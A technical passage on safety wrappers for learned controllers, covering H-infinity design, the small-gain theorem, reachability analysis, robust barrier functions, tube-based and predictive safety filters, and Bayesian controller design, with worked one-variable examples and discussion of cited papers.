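Here x is the deviation from the set point, u the command and w the disturbance. Without a command, the deviation grows by a factor of 2.7 every second. Suppose the controller applies u = −kx. The engineer wants small deviations and small commands, so the output to keep small is the pair z = (x, u). Under feedback the plant follows dx/dt = −(k − 1)x + w, which is stable if k is greater than 1. The amplification from w to z at frequency ω is

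$$\frac{\sqrt{1+k^2}}{\sqrt{\omega^2+(k-1)^2}}.$$

This is largest at ω = 0, where it equals the norm of the loop, √(1 + k²)/(k − 1). The most damaging disturbance for its energy is therefore a long, steady push. The LQR gain for the cost x² + u² is k = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, which gives a norm of 1.85.

### The small-gain theorem

The norm matters for safety because it determines how much model error the loop can tolerate. Let M be the nominal loop from w to z, and suppose the model error acts as an unknown stable system Δ that takes z as input and returns w. By the small-gain theorem, the combined loop is stable if ‖M‖ · ‖Δ‖ is less than 1.

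If g is the product of the two norms, a signal of size 1 that enters the loop has size at most g after one circuit, at most g² after two, and so on. The total is at most 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g) when g is less than 1, so a finite input produces a finite response. Peet gives the formal version in his lecture notes, using the same geometric series to show that the loop's equations have a bounded solution. The argument needs only a limit on how much Δ amplifies, so Δ can be nonlinear or vary in time.

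For linear loops the theorem also has a converse, taught to NASA engineers in the workshop lecture *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025). If Δ may be any stable linear system of size up to m, and ‖M‖ exceeds 1/m, then some permitted Δ makes the loop unstable. One such Δ has a response of exactly 1/M at a frequency where M amplifies by more than 1/m. A sine wave at that frequency returns from each circuit of the loop unchanged and never dies out. The exact margin for this kind of error is therefore 1/‖M‖. The lecture recommends running the destabilising Δ in a detailed nonlinear simulation to see whether it causes trouble there too.

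NASA also gives an example of a design that looks fine by an older test but fails the theorem's condition. The nominal plant is 5/(s + 2), and its relative error may be 10% at low frequencies, rising to 100% at about 20 radians per second. A slow controller, which responds up to about 6 radians per second, gives a weighted norm of 0.3, so it would tolerate more than three times the assumed error. A fast controller, which responds up to 30 radians per second, gives 1.4. Its phase margin, the classical measure of how much extra lag a loop can take, is a comfortable 76 degrees, but an error only 70% as large as the set permits makes it oscillate at 199 radians per second. This happens because the fast controller relies on the model at frequencies where the model may be completely wrong.

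In the one-variable example, suppose the real plant is dx/dt = (1 + a)x + (1 + b)u. The model error, of size √(a² + b²), then acts as a disturbance w = ax + bu. With the LQR gain, the theorem guarantees stability for errors of size up to 1/1.85 = 0.54.

### The Riccati equation

H-infinity design chooses the controller to make the norm small. George Zames posed the problem in 1981 in terms of inputs and outputs. The first general solutions needed several matrix equations of growing size and produced complicated controllers. *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle, Glover and colleagues, 1989) reduced the work to two equations, each the size of the plant model. Only one equation is needed if the controller can measure the state exactly.

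The engineer writes the plant as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax + B_1 w + B_2 u, \qquad z = (C_1 x,\ u),$$

picks a target γ for the norm, and solves the Riccati equation

$$A^{\top}X + XA + X\big(\gamma^{-2}B_1B_1^{\top} - B_2B_2^{\top}\big)X + C_1^{\top}C_1 = 0$$

for the matrix X. Under mild conditions on the model, a controller with a norm below γ exists exactly when this equation has a stabilising solution with no negative eigenvalues, and u = −B₂ᵀXx is then such a controller. If there is no such solution, the target is too ambitious. The engineer raises γ and tries again, or lowers it after a success, until the range is narrow enough.

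The equation differs from LQR's only in the term γ⁻²B₁B₁ᵀ, which describes where the disturbance enters the plant. LQR has no such term because, as the first section noted, noise doesn't change its best command. As γ grows, the term goes to zero and the H-infinity controller approaches the LQR controller.

For the example, all the matrices equal 1, the gain k equals X, and the equation becomes

$$1 + 2k - \big(1-\gamma^{-2}\big)k^2 = 0.$$

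At γ = 2, the positive solution is k = 3.10. The table gives the result for several targets. The average cost is the long-run mean of x² + u² when w is white noise of unit intensity, and equals (1 + k²)/(2(k − 1)).

| Target γ | Gain k | Norm achieved | Model error tolerated | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LQR) | 2.41 | 1.85 | 0.54 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 3.10 | 1.55 | 0.64 | 2.53 |
| 1.5 | 4.04 | 1.37 | 0.73 | 2.85 |
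| 1.2 | 7.01 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 4.17 |

Compared with LQR, aiming for γ = 2 raises the tolerated error by 19% and the average cost by less than 5%. The average cost rises because the commands are stronger. Their mean square increases from 2.06 to 2.29, while that of the deviation falls from 0.35 to 0.24. Raising the tolerated error further increases the average cost more and more steeply. At a tolerated error of 0.85, the average cost is 73% higher than with LQR. No gain can tolerate an error of 1, because an error of that size can disconnect the actuator (b = −1).

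The difference between the first two rows can determine whether a plant is stable. Suppose the real plant drifts slightly faster than the model and its actuator has lost more than half its strength, so that dx/dt = 1.2x + 0.45u. The error has size 0.59. The deviation then grows at 11% per second under the LQR gain but shrinks at 19% per second under the gain of 3.10.

### The disturbance as an opponent

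The same equation also solves a zero-sum game. One player chooses the command u to make the integral of x² + u² − γ²w² small, and an opponent chooses the disturbance w to make it large. Each unit of disturbance energy the opponent uses lowers the integral by γ². If the opponent cannot make the integral positive, the output energy, which is the integral of x² + u², never exceeds γ² times the disturbance energy. This is the norm bound.

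For the one-variable plant, a rearrangement proves this. Differentiating kx² along the motion of the plant and using the Riccati equation gives

$$x^2+u^2-\gamma^2w^2 + \frac{d}{dt}\big(kx^2\big) = (u+kx)^2 - \gamma^2\big(w-\gamma^{-2}kx\big)^2.$$

Choosing u = −kx makes the first square on the right zero. The second square has a minus sign, so the right-hand side is then at most zero. Integrating from a start at x = 0 shows that the energy of z is at most γ² times the energy of w. The opponent's best choice is w = γ⁻²kx, which makes the second square zero too. At γ = 2, this push is 0.77x, which is always away from the set point and grows with the plant's distance from it.

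Hajar, Ghane and Hassibi (2025), in *Beyond Quadratic Costs*, call this game contrived because the opponent can react only to past events, while the H-infinity guarantee covers every finite-energy disturbance, including one planned with knowledge of the future. Their objection is to the game interpretation and doesn't weaken the guarantee, since the rearrangement above holds for every w, however it arises.

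A controller that receives only noisy measurements needs an estimator, which comes from the second Riccati equation. In LQG control, the engineer can design the Kalman filter without knowing how the controller will use the estimate. Doyle and colleagues show that this separation is weaker in H-infinity design. The estimator is designed as if the worst-case disturbance were acting, and its gain depends on the command it has to estimate. The two Riccati solutions must also satisfy a joint condition, so a γ that works for control alone and for estimation alone can still fail for the two together.

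### What the linear guarantee leaves out

An H-infinity bound limits the output's energy relative to the disturbance's energy, so it doesn't prevent the state from crossing a limit. In the example, a steady push of 1 holds the plant at a deviation of 1/(k − 1), which is 0.71 with the LQR gain and 0.48 with the gain of 3.10. If the plant must stay within 0.4 of its set point, both controllers fail even though they satisfy their norm bounds.

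The bound also assumes that the actuator can deliver any command. Suppose u must stay between −1 and 1. At a deviation of 1, the gain of 3.10 produces a command of −3.10, but the plant receives −1, which only just cancels its own drift. Beyond that point, the deviation grows even without a disturbance. Treating the missing part of the command as model error does not solve the problem, because nearly the whole command is missing when it far exceeds the actuator's limit. The error is then close to 1, and the loop tolerates only 0.64.

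A third difficulty is that the small-gain theorem can handle a nonlinear controller, such as a learned one, only if its amplification has a known limit. Lecture notes from LTH, the engineering faculty in Lund, show that a fixed function whose output never exceeds K times its input has gain K. If a learned controller adds a correction v to the linear command −3.10x, the loop is therefore stable as long as |v| stays below 2.10|x|. A neural network that outputs even a tiny correction at x = 0 breaks this condition, because the bound there is zero. *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications* (Jiang, Teel and Praly, 1994) gives a more flexible theorem, in which the gain can vary with the size of the signal. It still requires a bound on every part of the loop, whereas a wrapper's safety proof needs no bound on the learned controller.

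An engineer can get around these problems by using the linear controller only as a backup, in a region small enough that it never saturates. Suppose the disturbance stays between −0.5 and 0.5 and the command between −1 and 1. With the gain of 3.10, the command stays within its limits for deviations up to 1/3.10 = 0.32, and the backup keeps the plant in that region. With the LQR gain, the region extends to 0.41. The more robust controller has the smaller certified region because its higher gain reaches the actuator's limit at a smaller deviation. Both regions are smaller than necessary, since full command can hold the plant up to a deviation of 0.5.

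### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Reachability analysis finds the largest such region. The engineer specifies a failure set, the states the plant must never enter, and a range for the disturbance at each instant. The computation assigns each state a value V, the closest the plant will come to the failure set if the controller does its best and the disturbance its worst. In the formulation of Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*,

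$$V(x,t) = \inf_{d}\ \sup_{u}\ \min_{\tau\in[t,T]}\ \ell\big(x(\tau)\big),$$

where ℓ is the distance to the failure set, negative inside it, and T is the end of the period to protect. The states with V(x, 0) > 0 are those from which the controller can avoid failure until T against every allowed disturbance. The disturbance may react to the present command but not to future ones.

The solution works backwards from T, where V equals ℓ. At each earlier moment, the computer finds for every state the command that raises V fastest against the worst disturbance,

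$$\max_{u}\ \min_{d}\ \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d),$$

updates V accordingly, and caps it at ℓ, because the plant's closest approach cannot be further away than it is now. The maximising command is also the backup controller.

The descending vehicle in the first section is a small example of this problem. Its worst-case trigger height of 0.67 m is the edge of the safe set at 2 m/s. This height is also enough if d changes during the descent, as long as d stays below 2.

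In the one-variable plant, the command is limited to ±1, the disturbance is limited to ±0.5, and failure means a deviation of 2 or more. The controller can avoid failure for one second from any deviation below 1.05, for three seconds from below 0.57, and for five seconds from below 0.51. For unlimited time, the limit is 0.5. A wrapper that checks only a short period can therefore certify states from which failure is only postponed. The engineer has to extend the computation until the set of certified states stops shrinking.

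The engineer does nearly all the computation offline and stores V and its gradient. During operation, the wrapper looks up V at the current state and switches to the backup when V is close to zero. Otherwise, it leaves the learned controller's actions unchanged. No other wrapper for the same model set can intervene later and still guarantee safety.

The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A standard solver stores V on a grid, and with 100 points per state variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. Engineers can therefore apply the method directly only to plants with a few state variables, or to simplified models of larger ones.

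Wang, Borquez and Bansal apply reachability to a learned model. They train several neural networks on the same data, take the average as the nominal model, and use a multiple of the spread between the networks as the range of possible error. One error term shifts the plant's drift, and another changes the effect of each command. Many earlier methods let the error depend only on the state, which makes the reachability game easier to solve but assumes the same range of error for small and large commands.

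With both terms, the best command for each actuator is full command in one direction if that raises V even under the worst error, full command in the other direction if that does, and zero if neither does. So the backup doesn't use an actuator when model error leaves it unclear whether doing so would help or harm. In tests on a simulated pendulum and a small wheeled robot, the method was safe without being overly restrictive.

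The safety result holds if the real error lies within the assumed range at every state. The spread between networks, which the paper calls a heuristic measure, doesn't guarantee this, because networks trained on the same data can agree closely where all of them are wrong. The method doesn't specify how large a multiple of the spread would be enough.

### Robust control barrier functions

A barrier function replaces the grid with a formula. The engineer chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and requires every command to satisfy

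$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big),$$

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so the plant cannot cross. In each control cycle, the wrapper finds the command closest to the learned controller's that satisfies the inequality.

Model error makes the true rate of change of h uncertain, and a robust barrier function adds a margin for it. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* uses the condition

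$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\mu(x,u) - L_h\,\beta\,\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma(x,u)} \ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(x)\big) + \frac{\epsilon}{2}.$$

The first term is the rate of change that a Gaussian process predicts for h. The second subtracts the largest error that the model's error bars allow, where Σ contains the posterior variances, β scales the error bars and L_h is the steepest slope of h. The margin ε/2 keeps the plant slightly inside the boundary.

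Suppose the one-variable plant has the upper limit x ≤ 0.5, with h = 0.5 − x and α(h) = 5h, and the disturbance is again at most 0.5. Without the extra ε/2, the robust condition simplifies to u ≤ 2 − 6x. At x = 0.1, this permits every command the actuator can deliver. At x = 0.4, it requires u ≤ −0.4, whereas a wrapper without the disturbance margin would accept anything up to 0.1. At the boundary, it requires u ≤ −1, which is the actuator's full negative command. A smaller α would make the wrapper intervene earlier and more gently. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes u ≤ −2x, so the wrapper would already be correcting the learned controller at x = 0.1.

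During operation, the wrapper solves only a small optimisation problem, whose size depends mainly on the number of commands. Engineers can therefore use barrier functions on robots with far too many state variables for a grid. With a known model, the problem is a quadratic program, since the inequality is linear in the command. If the error bars widen with the size of the command, the problem becomes a second-order cone program, which standard software also solves quickly.

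The hard part is finding an h that marks the limits correctly and ensures that, at every state in the safe set, some available command satisfies the inequality. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, construct h from an approximate model and assume that it remains a valid barrier function for the real plant. They describe this assumption as standard in the field and say that many plants meet it if the engineer knows how the actuators can influence the state. Wang, Borquez and Bansal object that a large model error can easily violate the assumption, and that it is difficult to tell when this has happened. Reachability avoids the assumption by computing the safe set for the whole range of errors, but this computation requires the grid.

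### Tubes around a planned path

A predictive wrapper plans several steps ahead in every cycle. It searches for a sequence of commands that begins with the learned controller's command, respects all limits, and ends in a region the engineer already knows is safe. With a perfect model, it would only need to check the predicted path. But disturbances make the real path stray from the plan, and checking every possible disturbance sequence becomes impractical after a few steps.

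Tube-based control handles disturbances by splitting the command in two. The planner chooses a path for a plant without disturbances, and a fixed feedback rule pulls the real plant back towards it. The engineer computes in advance how far the real plant can stray, which defines a tube around the plan. The planner then works with tighter limits, keeping the planned path at least one tube width away from each state limit and leaving part of the actuator's range free for the feedback.

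With a feedback gain k from the table, the distance e from the planned path follows de/dt = −(k − 1)e + w, where w is the disturbance. If the disturbance is at most 0.5 and the plant starts inside the tube, the distance never exceeds 0.5/(k − 1).

| Feedback gain | Width of tube on each side | Command reserved for feedback | Command left for the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.41 (LQR) | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
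| 3.10 (γ = 2) | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

The H-infinity gain gives a narrower tube and also leaves the planner more of the actuator's range. Its commands are stronger for a given deviation, but the deviations are smaller. The planned path can rest at any deviation up to 0.26, the largest that the remaining command can hold. Adding the tube width of 0.24 gives 0.5, which matches the limit from reachability analysis. The LQR gain gives 0.15 + 0.35, also 0.5. In plants with several state variables, the tube and reachability calculations rarely agree this closely, because engineers usually replace the exact tube with a larger box or ellipsoid.

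The engineer computes the feedback rule, the tube, the tighter limits and the final safe region offline. The wrapper overrides the learned controller's command when no acceptable plan begins with it, and instead uses the acceptable plan whose first command is closest to it. For a linear plant with two commands per step and a plan of 20 steps, the online problem is a quadratic program with about 40 unknowns. Its size grows with the length of the plan and the number of commands, so the method can handle many more state variables than a grid-based method can. Both the optimisation and the tube are much harder to compute for a nonlinear plant.

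The method also ensures that the wrapper always has an acceptable plan, as long as the disturbance stays within its bound. If the plant was inside the tube at the last step, the wrapper can still follow the rest of the last plan and then use the safe controller for the final region.

### When no command passes the test

Robust barrier functions have no such reserve. Suppose the error bound in the one-variable plant is 0.8 instead of 0.5. The condition becomes u ≤ 1.7 − 6x, which requires a stronger command than the actuator can deliver once x exceeds 0.45. The wrapper's optimisation problem therefore has no solution in the region closest to the plant's limit. The wrapper does not detect this in earlier cycles because each cycle checks only that an acceptable command exists at that time.

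A wrapper may find no safe command either because none exists or because its error bars are too wide. If the real disturbance can reach 0.8, full command can hold the plant only up to a deviation of 0.2, so the engineer has chosen a safe set that is too large, and no measurement will change that. If the real disturbance never exceeds 0.4 and the rest of the 0.8 comes from wide error bars, a safe command does exist, and more data would help the wrapper identify it.

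Using proven error bounds makes it more likely that no available action will satisfy the wrapper's worst-case safety condition. In the theorem that Castañeda and colleagues use, the Gaussian process's standard deviation is multiplied by at least √(300 κ ln³((N + 1)/δ)), where N is the number of measurements, δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails, and κ measures how much the data can reveal about the unknown function. With 100 measurements and δ = 0.05, this factor exceeds 360 even if κ is only 1. Few plants have an actuator strong enough to compensate for such a wide error bound.

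Castañeda and colleagues try to collect the necessary data early. Their example is adaptive cruise control, where the algorithm must learn how the car responds to braking before the car gets close to the one in front. While the road is still clear, the algorithm checks whether the uncertainty is small enough for at least one safe direction of command. If it isn't, the algorithm applies commands in that direction and measures the response. It learns only the error in the barrier inequality, a single number for each state and command, rather than the full dynamics.

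*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, by Capone, Cosner and colleagues, presents an algorithm that starts exploring when the condition is about to become infeasible. It applies the command with the best optimistic forecast, meaning the one for which h could rise fastest within the error bars. After a short interval Δt, it adds the measured response to the data and checks again whether any command passes the robust test. If one does, the wrapper resumes normal operation; otherwise, the algorithm applies the command that now has the best optimistic forecast.

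The proof compares how fast the algorithm learns with how fast the plant can approach the boundary. The algorithm experiments only when even the best pessimistic forecast is at or below −α(h) + ε/2. By assumption, the real plant always has a command that achieves at least −α(h) + ε. The optimistic and pessimistic forecasts for the command it tries must therefore differ by at least ε/2, so it experiments only where the model's uncertainty is still large. A function with a bounded norm allows only a limited number of such experiments before the error bars become narrow enough. The plant also has a maximum speed, so h can fall only a little during each interval. If the intervals are short enough, the experiments end before the plant reaches the boundary.

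The theorem as printed requires the sampling interval Δt to be larger than a threshold, but the proof works only if Δt is smaller, which is consistent with the surrounding advice to sample frequently. Halving the margin ε at least quadruples the bound on the number of experiments and halves the distance over which the plant can carry them out, so Δt must be at least eight times shorter.

In the first of two simulations, a car had to keep at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front. The algorithm had no prior model of the car, only ten data points for setting the kernel. With a measurement interval of 10⁻⁵ seconds, the car stayed safe for the full 100 seconds. The robust condition was often infeasible at first, but the algorithm had collected enough data after about six seconds. The researchers also ran 100 simulations from different starting points at each of several sampling rates. At low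 rates, the algorithm sometimes failed, though less often than one that experimented with random commands.

An interval of 10⁻⁵ seconds requires 100,000 measurements a second, whereas the simulated wrappers of Hobbs and colleagues take ten. The algorithm also has to measure how fast the state is changing. If a car calculated its acceleration from two speed readings taken 10⁻⁵ seconds apart, each accurate to 0.01 m/s, the error could exceed 1,000 m/s². The car would need a sensor that measures acceleration directly, and an actuator that responds within the interval.

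The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Besides the norm bound from the previous section, the engineer must know the noise level, the plant's maximum speed and the slope of h. The plant must also start well inside the safe set. The margin ε is the hardest requirement to check because it concerns the real plant. An engineer who knows almost nothing about the dynamics must still supply a function h for which a safe command always exists with that margin. Capone, Cosner and colleagues suggest starting with a small region that is easy to control and enlarging it as data come in. This makes the assumption more plausible, but the engineer still has to justify the first region without data.

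## Designing a wrapper for expected performance

Expected-performance design weights each plant in the model set by its posterior probability, whereas worst-case design protects every plant equally, however poorly it fits the data. The engineer forms the posterior, samples plants from it, and chooses the controller with the lowest average cost over those plants.

For linear plants, the first two steps are easy, but the averaging is difficult. If the noise covariance is known and the prior over the entries of A and B is flat or normal, the posterior is normal. If the covariance is also unknown, a standard sampling algorithm alternates between drawing A and B given the covariance and drawing the covariance given A and B.

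### Why the average cost is infinite

Under the feedback u = −kx, a plant with one state variable, x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t, multiplies its deviation by s = a − bk at each step and adds noise. If s lies between −1 and 1, the long-run mean square of the deviation is the noise variance divided by 1 − s². Otherwise the mean square grows without limit and the cost is infinite.

If the posterior for a and b is normal, s is also normal, whatever the gain k. A normal distribution gives some probability to every interval, so every gain has some chance of making the plant unstable. Because instability has infinite cost, even a tiny chance of it makes the expected cost infinite for every gain, so expected cost cannot be used to rank them.

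Umenberger and Schön (2018), in *Learning convex bounds for linear quadratic control policy synthesis*, state the problem slightly differently. They say the expected cost is infinite because the posterior almost surely includes plants that no controller can stabilise. In the one-variable example, those are the unstable plants with b exactly zero, which have probability zero under a normal posterior. The expected cost is infinite even without them, because any single gain fails to stabilise a whole range of plants.

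Limiting the length of the run makes the average finite but not useful, because the few plants that the gain fails to stabilise soon determine it almost entirely. Suppose s has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, so that the gain stabilises 99.9% of plants. Without noise, if the deviation starts at 1, its average square is 0.02 after 10 steps, about 390 after 20, and over a billion after 30.

The engineer has to exclude a margin of nearly unstable plants as well as the plants that the gain makes unstable. Near s = 1, the cost grows like 1/(1 − s), and the integral of that function up to 1 is infinite, so excluding only the unstable plants would still leave the expected cost infinite.

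### Optimising over sampled plants

Umenberger and Schön therefore truncate the posterior. They draw many plants, discard the 5% with the lowest posterior density, and discard any that no controller could stabilise. From the remainder they keep M plants θ₁, …, θ_M and look for the gain matrix K that minimises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} J(K,\theta_i).$$

One unstable plant among the M makes this sum infinite, so the search can only accept gains that stabilise all of them, regardless of how probable each plant is. Practical Bayesian design of this kind therefore contains a worst-case stability condition. The 95% region acts as a model set, a gain must stabilise every plant sampled from it, and the average is used only to choose among the gains that do. The 5% of plants outside the region are no better protected than plants outside the set in a minimax design.

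To compute the cost for one plant, the algorithm finds the smallest positive definite matrix X_i that satisfies

$$X_i \succeq (A_i - B_iK)^{\top}X_i(A_i - B_iK) + Q + K^{\top}RK,$$

where Q and R are the weights on deviation and effort, and ⪰ means that the difference between the two sides has no negative eigenvalues. Such a matrix exists only if K stabilises the plant, and multiplying it by the noise covariance and taking the trace gives the cost. The trouble is that K and X_i multiply each other, so the problem is not convex and a solver can get stuck in a poor solution.

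The algorithm starts by requiring all M plants to share a single matrix X. This makes the problem convex, so standard software can solve it in one step, but the resulting gain is very conservative. The algorithm then gives each plant its own matrix X_i and rewrites the condition so that the nonconvexity lies in the inverse of X_i. It replaces the inverse with a linear approximation around the current solution. For a single number, this replaces the curve 1/x with a tangent. The tangent never lies above the curve, so the new condition is stricter than the true one, and the new problem gives an upper bound on the average cost that is exact at the current gain. The algorithm minimises this bound, draws a new tangent at the result, and repeats. The average cost cannot rise between rounds, and it usually settles at a local minimum.

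If a single matrix X shows that K stabilises every sampled plant, it also shows that K stabilises every weighted average of those plants. This proof doesn't cover the improved gain unless the engineer adds the shared condition back, which reduces performance somewhat. Without the proof, stability on 100 samples is fairly weak evidence that the gain stabilises the whole region. A gain that failed on 3% of the region would still pass 100 random samples about 5% of the time, and the evidence is weaker here because the algorithm fitted the gain to the samples.

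### The simulated benchmark

Umenberger and Schön tested the method on a slightly unstable linear plant whose state variables each grow by about 1% per step and weakly affect their neighbours. The data came from six-step experiments with random commands. They used 50 such experiments to design controllers by several methods, then tried each controller on 5,000 new plants from the 95% region. The table gives the median percentage of those plants that each method's controller left unstable, over 50 repetitions.

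| State variables | LQR for the true plant | LQR for the estimated plant | Worst-case design | Average cost over samples | Estimated-plant cost, stability on samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.6% | 28.75% | 0% | 0.10% | 1.35% |
| 6 | 95.37% | 58.41% | 0% | 0.18% | 1.76% |
| 9 | 99.6% | 81.9% | 0% | 0.24% | 1.40% |
| 12 | 100% | 94.28% | 0%, but no controller in 46% of trials | 0.27% | 1.27% |

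LQR does badly here because the benchmark weights effort a thousand times more heavily than deviation, so the optimal controller only just stabilises the plant. In a one-variable version with the same weights, the optimal gain gives s = 0.97, and an error of about 0.03 in a can make the loop unstable. Fifty experiments of this kind determine a only to within roughly 0.03.

The averaging method left very few plants unstable, though it used only 100 samples in a space of up to 288 unknown coefficients. With three state variables and at least 800 samples, it stabilised the whole region with very high probability. It also achieved much lower costs on the true plant than the methods with robust guarantees. With only five experiments, those methods usually found no stabilising controller, while averaging found one in most trials. Umenberger and Schön caution against ranking the methods by cost,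 because the worst-case method is designed to bound the cost rather than to make it low on one particular plant.

The method in the last column of the table minimises the cost for the estimated plant and only requires stability on the samples. It doesn't average costs, yet its costs were also much lower than those of the robust methods. Much of the saving therefore seems to come from checking stability plant by plant instead of over a simpler but larger set. Averaging appears to add robustness, since it cut the share of unstable plants from over 1% to a fraction of that. A gain that leaves some samples barely stable has a high average cost, because a plant with s = 0.99 has about ten times the mean-square deviation of one with s = 0.9.

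### The inverted pendulum

The method also worked on a real machine, a pendulum on a motor-driven rotating arm. To collect data, Umenberger and Schön started with the pendulum upright, applied commands that could not keep it there, and recorded the angles and speeds 100 times a second until it tilted by more than 20 degrees. Each recording lasted at most five seconds. Using 100 samples from the posterior, the averaging method produced controllers that balanced the pendulum with low control cost even with very few recordings, and adding more data soon made little difference.

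The worst-case methods needed limits on the errors in A and B. Umenberger and Schön set these to the largest errors among 5,000 samples from the 95% region, but the design problems had no solution. Even after they divided the limits by 100, there was still no solution when they had little data. The controllers that the worst-case methods did produce used larger motor commands.

The experiment shows that averaging can produce a working controller from a few seconds of data, but it is weaker evidence against worst-case design. After the division by 100, the worst-case controllers no longer had a guarantee for the 95% region. The original limits also described that region crudely, because they allowed the largest error in every direction at once, even those where the recordings had already determined the coefficients well. A worst-case design for the region itself might have had a solution.

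### From average cost to probability of violation

A controller with a low average cost can be a good backup near a set point, but its average cost is a poor guide to how often the plant will cross a limit. Suppose noise keeps the deviation of a stable plant normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the limit is 4. The plant will violate the limit on average at about one step in 16,000. If the controller runs ten times a second, that is about one violation every 26 minutes.

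A wrapper therefore usually needs a chance constraint, and it matters whether the stated probability applies to one step or to the whole run. The predictive safety filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) applies it to the whole run, requiring the plant to respect its limits jointly at all times with at least a chosen probability p.

The filter works like the tube-based wrapper from the previous section. It changes the learned controller's command only if no plan that begins with that command both respects the limits and ends in a region where the engineer already has a safe controller.

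Two features adapt the filter to a learned model. The plan may visit only states and commands for which the posterior's error bars, at probability p, are small enough. The filter can then work with a model that is good in some places and poor in others. The limits also become stricter along the plan to leave room for prediction errors. At step i, the plan has to stay within a fraction 1 − ε_i of each limit, where

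$$\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}.$$

The number ε is the error added at each step, and ρ < 1 describes how quickly feedback could remove an error. The engineer needs to know that such feedback exists but doesn't have to construct it, because the filter corrects errors by replanning.

When no full-length plan exists, the filter falls back on the rest of its last successful plan, as the tube-based wrapper does, but recomputes it at each step to correct for prediction errors.

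The proof uses the probability p only once, to state that the error bars contain the true error at every state, command and time with probability at least p. If they do, the rest of the argument is deterministic, and the plant never crosses a limit. This works because the plant in the theorem has no random noise. The only uncertainty is about fixed parameters, so the posterior is either right or wrong about them for the entire run.

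Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging down (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees) without passing 185 degrees. The initial data covered only movements near the bottom. The learning algorithm applied full torque in one direction, then the other, and varied when it switched. The only final region was a small area around the bottom, so the filter allowed a rise only if it had a plan to bring the pendulum back down within 20 steps, or one second. After eight attempts and about 30 seconds of operation, the pendulum reached the upright position with no violation. Without the filter, the same algorithm broke the limits.

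The theorem doesn't strictly cover this test. It guarantees that for every ε the filter can tolerate some size of model error, but Wabersich and Zeilinger found a workable combination by simulation, with ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99. At these values, the permitted range shrinks by 38% by the end of a 20-step plan and would vanish by the end of a 58-step plan. Their model was also a polynomial in the angle, whereas gravity acts on a pendulum through the sine of the angle, so no choice of parameters could have made it exact.

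### From one step to a whole run

Other chance constraints, such as the one Farokhi and colleagues prove for their learning filter, apply to one step at a time. If each step is safe with probability 99.9% and the steps are independent, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with probability

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.368.$$

At ten steps a second, the run lasts 100 seconds. With a per-step figure that sounds cautious, the machine therefore has little more than a one-in-three chance of finishing the run without a violation.

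Engineers usually limit the risk over a whole run with the union bound. The probability that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. To keep the total risk at or below δ, the engineer can allow each of the T steps a risk of δ/T. For a total risk of 0.1% over 1,000 steps, each step can have a failure probability of at most one in a million.

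If the prediction error is normal, this requires a safety margin of 4.75 standard deviations, instead of 3.09 for 0.1% per step. An hour of operation, or 36,000 steps, requires about 5.4. The margin grows slowly with the length of the run, but the calculation depends on the probability of increasingly rare errors. Few engineers have enough data to check that the error exceeds 4.75 standard deviations only once in a million steps.

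The union bound can also be far too cautious when failures tend to occur together. In the running example, a trigger height of 0.54 m covers the disturbance d with 95% probability. If d is constant over 1,000 descents, the probability of any crash is still 5%, because the vehicle crashes either every time or never. If wind produces a new, independent d with the same distribution on each descent, a crash is almost certain. To keep the total risk at 5%, the union bound allows a risk of 0.005% per descent in both cases, which requires a trigger height of 1.06 m. That height is about right for the wind but nearly twice what the constant disturbance requires.

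An engineer should treat parameters that stay fixed during a run separately from noise that changes at every step. A single credible region for the fixed parameters covers the whole run, as in Wabersich and Zeilinger's proof. Only the noise needs a risk budget that shrinks as the number of steps grows.

### Filters built on neural-network ensembles

Gaussian processes become slow with large data sets, so researchers have tried to build predictive filters on neural networks. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) present one such filter, UPSi, in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*. It uses an ensemble of several networks, each trained to predict a mean and a variance for the next state. The variances estimate the plant's random noise, and the disagreement between the means indicates how little information the training data contain about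 a given state and command.

Wang, Borquez and Bansal used disagreement of this kind as the range of possible model error. UPSi uses it as an entry condition. For each state variable, the filter computes the ratio

$$\frac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{noise variance} + \text{disagreement variance}},$$

which is close to 1 where the networks agree. A plan may use only states and commands for which the average ratio is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and a single state variable, for example, the standard deviation of the disagreement may be at most a third of that of the noise. Inside the permitted region, the filter treats the model as correct and widens its predictions only for noise and for errors from linearising the model.

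The error bars are therefore valid only if agreement between the networks implies accuracy. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that the model has negligible bias wherever the ratio is high enough, and that the networks never underestimate the noise there. They also assume that the permitted region only grows as data come in, and that the engineer knows limits on how sharply the dynamics and the noise can vary. The bias assumption is the hardest to check because, as in the method of Wang, Borquez and Bansal, the networks can agree and all be wrong.

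Under these assumptions, the filter's predicted regions contain every state the plant can reach. Frauenknecht and colleagues checked this on a simulated cart with a balancing pole, using the true values of the limits and a model that met the entry condition. All 100,000 simulated paths stayed inside the predicted regions.

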